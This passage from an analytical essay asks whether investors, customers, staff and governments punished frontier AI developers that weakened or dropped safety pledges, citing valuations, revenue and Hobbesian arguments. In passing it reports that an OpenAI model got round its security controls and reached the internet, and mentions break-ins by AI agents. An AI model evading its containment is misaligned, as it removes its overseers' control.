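The allegation remains disputed. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm of its own accord. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it after building the model, and ran the tests that it says settle the matter. A company in that position will hardly ever find that it has broken a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) makes the same arrangement explicit by having the company follow the judgment of its chief executive or the officer in charge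 of the policy where the text is unintentionally ambiguous. OpenAI's case is new in that a court could overrule the company if California's Attorney General brought the question before it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse of the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to keep supplying existing customers in the meantime.

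Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not measure the danger of its own models against that of other companies' models, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a risk of catastrophe, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules substantially, but only after consulting governments.

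Anthropic revised the policy several times before it dropped the pledge. In October 2024 it reported four small failures to follow the first version exactly. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Strictly speaking, these are broken pledges, though trivial ones, and the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them. In two cases it responded partly by relaxing the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and it stopped requiring a fixed safety margin that it had been unable to measure.

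In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more substantial promise, made in 2023, to work out how to recognise the fourth safety level before it trained any model at the third. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it gave this up because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it brought the third-level safeguards into use. That same month it narrowed them, so that they no longer had to prevent theft of the models by employees with advanced access to them. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and the reasons may be good, but both changes came shortly before the old wording would have applied.

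The table shows how the rules on pausing changed.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever it lacks the safeguards for a model's level | Training: whenever it lacks the required security. Release: if temporary measures are not enough | When it has a significant lead, or when all its close competitors can show that their models are safe |
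| What if a rival is reckless? | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not stop, but must explain why it continues |
| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting an outside trust | The same | The same |

By May 2025, Anthropic's pledge depended to some extent on what its rivals did. In a footnote to the policy's section on changes, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of danger from AI and press the US government to regulate it. The company's changelog does not list this footnote among the notable changes in any version, and the policy's opening summary still described an unqualified commitment not to train or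 release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he grants that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause whatever happened, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post replied that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

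The texts support Karnofsky on the 2025 version and the commenter on the 2023 version. In the 2023 version, the emergency clause concerned rogue states and imminent catastrophe, and the footnote about other companies' models ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse. Someone who read that version and then took a job at Anthropic, or recommended the company to others, had good reason to think it would pause even if its competitors did not.

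### What replaced the pledge

The February 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could take over the work of top research teams, it recommends security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, as well as strong arguments that the models will not cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it will work towards these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

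In place of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company gave up a promise about future models, but GovAI, whose first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of the safeguards it already had in place.

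It kept a promise to delay in some circumstances, which it set out in an appendix. Suppose Anthropic builds what it calls a highly capable model, one that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. What it must do next depends on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if it comes to believe that it has lost its lead.
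- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If even one of those competitors cannot, the appendix does not require any delay. Anthropic must still describe the competition, set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the outside trust must approve the decision if the recklessness of others is a major reason for it.

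Anthropic expects the last situation, in which a promise to pause would also be most expensive because customers could go straight to a rival. About five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom was never in doubt, and it gives outsiders nothing to rely on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July, still contained the appendix on competitors.

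### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped development while the others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Suppose Anthropic's own work adds a risk r of catastrophe, while its presence among the leading developers lowers the risk from everybody else by b, through its research, its example and its influence on governments. If a pause removed both, it would make the world less safe only if b was larger than r. If r is one percentage point, for example, a pause would raise the total risk by one point if b is two points, but lower it by half a point if b is half a point.

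Anthropic does not estimate either quantity in the policy. A pause also might not remove all of b. Under the 2023 policy, the company would have kept working on safety measures and serving its customers during a pause, and it could have studied its existing models. But research on older models may become less useful as rivals' models pull ahead, and governments may pay less attention to a company that has fallen behind. How much of b would remain probably depends on the length of the pause. A company that stopped for two months to improve its security would lose much less influence than one that stopped for two years.

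Every developer can also make this argument. If five companies each believe that they are more careful than the rest, each can conclude that it does more good by continuing, and none will stop. At most one of them can be right, but none has to prove its claim before continuing. In 2023, Anthropic tried to avoid this race to the bottom by refusing to judge its models against those of other companies. It now hopes to avoid it by promising to match competitors who can show that they are safe.

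Competition was only part of Anthropic's case for the change. In its post announcing the policy, Anthropic says that its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models appeared before the trial ended. Anthropic argues that warnings based on such evidence would not persuade governments to act, and that the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation.

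Anthropic also doubted that it could ever meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security able to withstand the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge in name by defining the higher levels so that it would easily pass them. It says it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. That counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed.

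### A defensive violation or a change of mind?

Anthropic's argument about competitors sounds like a plea of defensive violation, which means not keeping a promise because one expects the other side not to keep theirs. Hobbes accepts that plea from people who have exchanged promises with nobody to enforce them. But Anthropic's rivals had not promised to pause if it did. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic had hoped they would imitate it, but doing so did not put them under any obligation to Anthropic.

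In its published reasons, Anthropic refers to a situation in which one developer pauses while the others carry on, which it says "has not yet arisen". It does not mention any retreat by the companies that had followed its example, though OpenAI had begun to retreat ten months earlier. Citing such a retreat would have been the best available defence, because it would have been a change since 2023.

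The old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without adequate protection or was about to. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and waited for that to happen before using the footnote, which would have been a defensive step on terms it had published in advance. Dropping the pledge first changed the company's default. Under the old policy it had to stop unless it could justify continuing, and under the new one it may continue unless one of the conditions for delay applies.

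Anthropic thus changed its mind and dropped the pledge, partly because of what it expected its rivals to do. It did not break the pledge, because no model had yet required a pause under the old rules. Such a model may not have been far off, though. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that this was becoming increasingly hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, since the company already had the security it required. The next threshold up required protection against theft by states, which Anthropic did not expect to achieve alone.

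The new appendix is closer to what Gauthier called constrained maximization, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate. Anthropic offers to hold back if its competitors can show that they are doing the same. Hobbes held that an offer becomes a covenant only when someone accepts it. Anthropic has not said how a competitor could accept this one, and it alone decides whether the others have done enough.

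## Did investors and customers leave the developers that dropped pledges?

Investors and customers mostly stayed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each weakened a safety pledge, kept one late, or faced a serious accusation of breaking one, and each was worth much more a few months later. If Hobbes's threat works on AI developers at all, investors and customers are well placed to carry it out, because developers need billions of dollars from them to train a frontier model.

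### Money before and after

The table below compares each developer's position before and after its main lapses. "Audited" figures come from annual accounts checked by an outside auditor, "company" figures from announcements by the company or its executives, and "sources" figures from journalists' unnamed sources. "Market" figures are the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

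Most of OpenAI's figures appear in Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) and Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The latest ones appear in Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. For Anthropic, Mezha's *Anthropic залучила $13 млрд і увійшла до числа найдорожчих стартапів світу* (2025) covers 2025, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* covers May 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* covers December. The other figures come from the companies' own announcements, Alphabet's annual reports and press coverage at the time.

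| Developer and event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team, May 2024 | Valuation $86bn, February 2024 (sources). Revenue $1bn in ChatGPT's first year (company) | Valuation $157bn, October 2024 (company). Revenue $1bn a quarter by the end of 2024 (company) |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, April 2025 | Valuation $300bn, March 2025 (company). Revenue $1bn a quarter at the end of 2024 (company) | Valuation $500bn, October 2025 (sources). Revenue $13.1bn in 2025 (company) |
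| The Midas Project accuses OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Valuation $500bn, October 2025 (sources). Revenue $13.1bn in 2025 (company) | Valuation $852bn in March 2026 and $1.25tn in November (company). Revenue about $10bn in the third quarter (sources) |
| Anthropic narrows its safeguards against theft, May 2025 | Valuation $61.5bn, March 2025 (company). Run rate about $1bn at the start of 2025 (company) | Valuation $183bn, September 2025 (company). Run rate over $5bn, August 2025 (company) |
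| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 24 February 2026 | Valuation $380bn and run rate $14bn, 12 February 2026 (company) | Run rate over $30bn in April and $47bn in May (company). Valuation $965bn in May (company) and about $1.63tn on 3 December (market) |
| Google publishes its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety reports late, March and April 2025 | Alphabet worth about $2tn, March 2025 (market). Revenue $350bn in 2024 (audited) | Alphabet worth about $3.8tn at the end of 2025 (market). Revenue $403bn in 2025 (audited) |
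| xAI misses its deadline for a safety framework, May to August 2025 | Valuation $80bn, March 2025 (company) | $20bn raised, January 2026 (company). Valuation $250bn on merging with SpaceX, February 2026 (sources) |

Anthropic's run rates are high compared with its revenue for the whole of 2025 because revenue was growing so fast that one month near the end of the year brought in far more than the average month. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, the company's prospectus put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, up from $386 million in 2024. American law requires an auditor to check annual figures of this kind before a company lists. Later figures support the run rates. A run rate of $47 billion in May means about $3.9 billion a month, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock analysis, gives Anthropic's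 revenue for April to June as $11.6 billion, which averages almost the same amount per month.

OpenAI's latest numbers are less consistent. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the business grew by 70% in the third quarter of 2026, Journal du Net reports, while the sources behind Interfax-Ukraine's figures put revenue growth at about 50%. Investors in a private company have to take such numbers largely on trust, so they probably care at least somewhat whether the company is truthful.

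### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its listing on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, the figure most news reports give. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) adds that the banks then used an option to buy 147 million more, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and selling shareholders received the rest. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

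At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion including stock that employees had yet to receive, and about $1.1 trillion without it. The shares briefly fell below that price in their first week, to $73.85, but reached $122.18 on 3 December. The company was then worth $1.63 trillion, again excluding the stock employees had yet to receive.

Investors could hardly have missed the complaint about broken promises. *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes an open letter and protests that same week by safety advocates who say the company has abandoned its commitments. But the investors reporters quoted were worried about other things, such as slowing growth, cheap rivals and a possible bubble in AI shares.

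Those worries greatly lowered the price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and some were considering $1.1 trillion after a sharp fall in technology shares. Investors were therefore willing to lower their valuations by hundreds of billions of dollars when they learned something that mattered to them, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they did so because of the dropped pledge.

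### Could the customers have left?

Customers could have left fairly easily. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing" (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that neither had a long-term contract. Most customers pay for what they use, so they can move their work to another company's model within weeks.

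Customers do move when a model disappoints them. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several models that people disliked, a strong new competitor from OpenAI, and concerns about how long Anthropic kept the data that customers gave one of its models. The last of these concerns how the company treats its own customers. The Pentagon, the best-known customer to break with Anthropic that year, did so because the company would not lift limits on military use of its models, not because the company had dropped a promise.

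A customer who left Anthropic over its dropped pledge and went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta would have been paying another pledge-breaker, since all three had weakened their own promises to pause. In Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, a merchant could replace a dishonest agent with one who had a good name. Buyers of frontier AI had no such choice unless they were willing to use a much weaker model.

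Some of the largest investors had even less freedom to leave. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. If either had refused to deal with Anthropic, it would have lost a buyer for its computing power and reduced the value of its Anthropic shares.

### What the figures leave out

The table is good evidence against one version of Hobbes's claim, that partners will shut out a known promise-breaker altogether. It cannot show whether the developers would have grown faster if they had kept their word.

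Anthropic's revenue grew at much the same rate before and after the company dropped its pledge. From the start of 2025 to 12 February 2026, its run rate rose from about $1 billion to $14 billion, or roughly 22% a month. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports an estimate by the broker GF Securities that the run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, which is growth of roughly 23% a month.

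But Anthropic's run rate might have grown by 25% a month if the company had kept the pledge, reaching about $93 billion by the end of October. In that case, dropping the pledge would have cost the company $12 billion a year in sales, about an eighth of that total, and the table would look the same as it does now.

Improvements in the models over the same months probably affected revenue more than anything in a safety policy. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Dropping the pledge could have reduced revenue even if total revenue grew, or it could have raised revenue if it let the company release models sooner or made investors less afraid of a pause.

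### How an event study would work

Economists usually deal with this problem by looking at how a company's share price moves when the news comes out. In an event study, they first use several months of ordinary trading to estimate how the company's shares tend to move with the market. They then work out how much the shares should have moved on the day of the news, and subtract this from what happened:

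abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and a is their average return when the market is flat. If b is 1.2 and a is zero, the shares should fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. If they fall by 4% instead, the abnormal return is −2.8%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a loss of $28 billion, which may be investors' reaction to the news.

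The method avoids the table's problem because a model's abilities change little in a day or two. But it needs a traded share price, news that investors did not expect, and no other important news at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private when they broke or dropped the pledges in the table, so they had no daily share price.

Alphabet was publicly traded, but Google's late report was too small an event to have a visible effect on its share price. If other news about the company typically moves the price by 1.5% a day, the late report would have had to lower Alphabet's value by about 3%, or $60 billion, for anyone to distinguish the effect from chance. Researchers reduce this problem by averaging over many companies. With 40 similar events, the daily noise would fall to about a quarter of one per cent, but there have not yet been 40 such events among frontier developers.

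No one seems to have published an event study of a dropped AI safety pledge. Until enough AI developers are publicly listed to attempt one, researchers could learn more from customers' spending. They could compare how spending with Anthropic changed after February 2026 among companies that had asked about safety policies when choosing a supplier and among similar companies that had not. If customers left because Anthropic changed its policy, spending should have fallen more in the first group.

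### When do companies lose their reputation?

Event studies of other kinds of corporate misconduct suggest an explanation for what happened to the AI developers. When a company is caught, its share price usually falls, partly because investors expect it to pay fines and compensation. Researchers subtract these expected payments and attribute the rest of the loss to a worse reputation, which means lost sales, more suspicious lenders and suppliers who want better terms.

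Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies that the securities regulator pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the loss from damaged reputation was more than seven and a half times as large as all legal penalties combined. A company that had inflated its market value by $100 million lost that amount when the truth came out, plus about $308 million more, of which some $36 million was for legal penalties and $271 million for lost reputation.

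The results for pollution were very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) examined 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' shares also fell, but by about as much as the companies would have to pay in fines, damages and cleanup. After subtracting those costs, the researchers found little sign that polluters lost anything more because customers or investors thought worse of them.

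The two studies differ in many ways apart from who was harmed, but John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) compared harm to different groups within one set of cases. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* covers companies that British financial regulators punished in the 2000s and early 2010s. The regulators normally said nothing in public until they had decided on a penalty, so the share price had not absorbed months of rumours before the announcement. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. But the researchers found a loss only where the company had wronged its customers or investors, not where it had wronged people it did no business with.

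Customers can follow this pattern without being callous. If a bank cheats some of its depositors, the others have reason to expect the same treatment. But when a factory poisons a river, its customers learn much less about whether their next delivery will arrive on time, and they may keep buying from it even if they disapprove.

The study of British regulators covers only a few dozen companies, and all three studies concern breaches of law, whereas most AI pledges were voluntary. Subtracting legal costs also gives only a rough measure of lost reputation, because investors have to guess what those costs will be. Volkswagen's shares, for instance, lost about a third of their value in two days in September 2015, after American regulators revealed that the company had cheated in emissions tests. Volkswagen eventually paid more than €30 billion in fines, refunds and other costs, so much of the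 fall may have reflected a sensible forecast of the bill rather than a punishment for harming outsiders. The company had also deceived its customers, many of whom had paid extra for what they thought was a clean engine.

### Whom does a safety pledge protect?

A promise to pause before building a dangerous model mostly protects outsiders. If someone used the model to make a biological weapon, anyone could be a victim, and most victims would never have paid for the model. Customers and investors would also be at risk, but as members of the public, much like the owners of a polluting factory who live downstream.

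Customers and investors may both gain commercially when the developer drops the pledge. A software company that pays for Claude gets the next version sooner, and the version it already uses works as well as before. Shareholders no longer have to fear that a test result will stop the developer from selling its best product. The British and American studies would therefore predict roughly what happened after February 2026, when safety advocates protested and sales kept growing.

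Investors do have some reason to care about safety, since a catastrophe could destroy the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of damage to its brand and results if it fails to manage safety risks. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of the cost. They would want the company to take some care, but far less than the people who would bear the other 85% would want.

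A few customers may also treat a safety pledge as a sign of general reliability. A hospital that cannot inspect a model might reasonably prefer a supplier that seems careful about everything. If that supplier drops a pledge, the hospital learns something about how the company behaves under pressure, and might look more closely at its promises about patient records. But the hospital mainly wants the records to be safe, and it can ask for that in a contract.

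A developer would therefore probably lose a lot of business if it broke a promise that directly protects its customers. If a company promised never to train its models on its clients' private code and then did so, the clients themselves would be wronged and would have good reason to expect it to happen again. The customers' worries about data retention are a mild example.

The same distinction applies to Hobbes's argument. Confederates expel a covenant-breaker because he may betray them next, but Hobbes gives them no comparable reason to expel a man who breaks his word to strangers. A band at war with its neighbours might find such a man useful.

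### What happened to developers that slowed down?

Partners who punish broken pledges might be expected to reward restraint, or at least tolerate it. In its prospectus, Anthropic says of trustworthy AI that "the market will reward it", but Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the same document calls the returns on safety spending unclear. Anthropic also warns investors that its precautions could put it behind competitors that take fewer.

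The first reactions to talk of restraint were negative. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. AI shares then fell sharply, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the promises also alarmed some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. Startups that built their products in the expectation of better models have reason to worry, but it is unclear how many moved their business elsewhere.

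Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's appeal. The company explained that he had meant future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. It had not yet held anything back from customers, so those who worried were reacting to what it might do later.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its security controls and reached the internet. It then cancelled the October release of a new model that had done badly in safety tests. That autumn it had trouble raising as much money as it wanted. It had hoped for at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), but it had to lower its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

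OpenAI's valuation came out about 11% below what it had asked for, or 17% below the higher asking price of $1.5 trillion given in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Over the same weeks, investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value by about a quarter, although Anthropic had not yet delayed a model. Investors had become warier of AI companies in general and do not seem to have singled out OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to blame its lower valuation on the delays.

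### Anthropic's delay and its share price

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model from November until January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives better security and better alignment as the reasons. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He called a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would continue if the company was not satisfied by January.

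Anthropic also moved staff from building models to making them safe. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was transferring more than 100 people, on top of dozens already moved. The company promised to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next, and Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Scripps News quotes him as saying that holding back models had led to "costly delays".

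Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, and its policy did not require it to stop now. Its shares rose by 15.9% that day to $106.45, their highest close so far, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. The rise is consistent with investors rewarding restraint but doesn't prove it.

One day's price is weak evidence for this, and this day's is weaker than most. An event study needs months of ordinary trading to establish how a share normally behaves, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement of the delay. In that time they had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, and by the previous Friday they had already recovered to 24% above their low.

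The index company MSCI also added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that Monday, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong sales in November and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) adds that AI shares were recovering generally and lists the delay as neutral news. *Anthropic-Aktie* suggests investors may have expected a cautious company to have an easier time with regulators, but says outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most.

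News of the delay was out before the market opened, and the shares opened at $96.71, about $5 above Friday's close. They gained nearly $10 more during the day. Investors may have needed a few hours to read a long essay and change their minds, but most of the response to a simple announcement would probably come early. Index funds tend to buy towards the close. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the delay explains at most the smaller part of the rise, and perhaps none of it.

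The day does show that a developer can announce a short delay without its investors rushing to sell. But this was an easy test, because Anthropic had already collected the money from its listing and didn't have to ask anyone to finance the pause. It also kept selling its existing models throughout. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for limits of their own. The essay may have made investors less afraid that OpenAI would race ahead.

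A longer delay would be more likely to drive away customers than investors. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so it can probably wait six weeks without losing many customers. If it waited six months while a competitor released something better, almost everything it sold would be old by its customers' standards, and few of them have contracts that require them to stay.

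## Did staff, allies or governments punish anyone, and for what?

Partners punished frontier developers, but rarely for breaking a safety pledge. The Pentagon imposed the harshest punishment when it cut Anthropic off in 2026 for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Staff also quit OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, and many safety researchers and advocates called Anthropic reckless. These people had more reason than most investors and customers to care about pledges, since some had joined a company, or recommended it to others, because of its promises.

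### Leaving OpenAI

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that former employees said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had also clashed personally.

No other departure has hurt a developer as much as the departure of Anthropic's founders hurt OpenAI, since Anthropic is now OpenAI's strongest rival and the more valuable of the two. But the harm took years to appear, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The founders also complained more about the character of OpenAI's leaders than about any particular broken pledge. This is close to Boonin-Vail's reading of Hobbes, in which confederates reject a man for his disposition.

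Hobbes's confederates throw the unreliable man out, but employees cannot throw out their employer. They have to leave instead, which may hurt them more than the company if it can replace them.

The next departures came in 2024 from the Superalignment team, which former staff say never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. The other leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also resigned. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* attributes his resignation to a disagreement over the company's commercial direction, although his farewell message said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion by April 2025 though it had released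 no product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month before them, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, and so risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists exposed them that May. The terms had seriously hindered the kind of exclusion Hobbes describes, because a developer's own staff are best placed to know whether it has kept its word, and OpenAI had given them a large financial reason to keep quiet.

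### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, drew far more attention when he quit in September 2026. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. When he resigned, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

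Leaving Anthropic cost Jacob Coxon money. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he feared competition would push developers to skip steps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

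Coxon acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that rival companies might agree to slow down together or accept a temporary ban on some advances. Four days later, Amodei published his appeal for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes the appeal as a response to Coxon, though Amodei had other reasons to speak up, including that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Still, Coxon probably achieved more by speaking out than by withdrawing his work.

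### Did the departures slow anyone down?

There is little sign that staff, allies or governments punished anyone. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, four months after the leaders of its Superalignment team left. Two months after Coxon resigned, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work.

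The departures did more damage to safety research at OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working there on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. If the staff who care most about a pledge leave first when the company breaks it, fewer people remain to object the next time.

The best available data on retention come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives SignalFire's figures for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire (2025) also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as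 to do the reverse.

We would expect these numbers if staff were leaving OpenAI for a company with a better record, but they are weak evidence of it. Meta lost an even larger share of its staff without a comparable walkout over safety. SignalFire itself says some of the movement was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Many of the two-year periods also ended before the 2024 resignations, and all ended before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

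Anthropic does not seem to have had trouble recruiting since then. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), a newsletter report from that August, says a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were joining Anthropic. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) says the company's recruits included John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. It also passes on a report that Amodei worried about newcomers drawn by the pay and not by the mission. If he was right, those newcomers cared less about Anthropic's promises than the people they replaced.

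Some people who left OpenAI later returned. In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, Renbarger and Weber (2026) report that OpenAI rehired three researchers from the startup Thinking Machines in one week of January 2026. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, returned in the summer of 2026, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build more capable ones).

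Employees who wanted to leave Anthropic after February 2026 for a developer with a better record had as little choice as its customers did. They could leave the industry, as Coxon did, but they would give up their pay and any influence from inside it.

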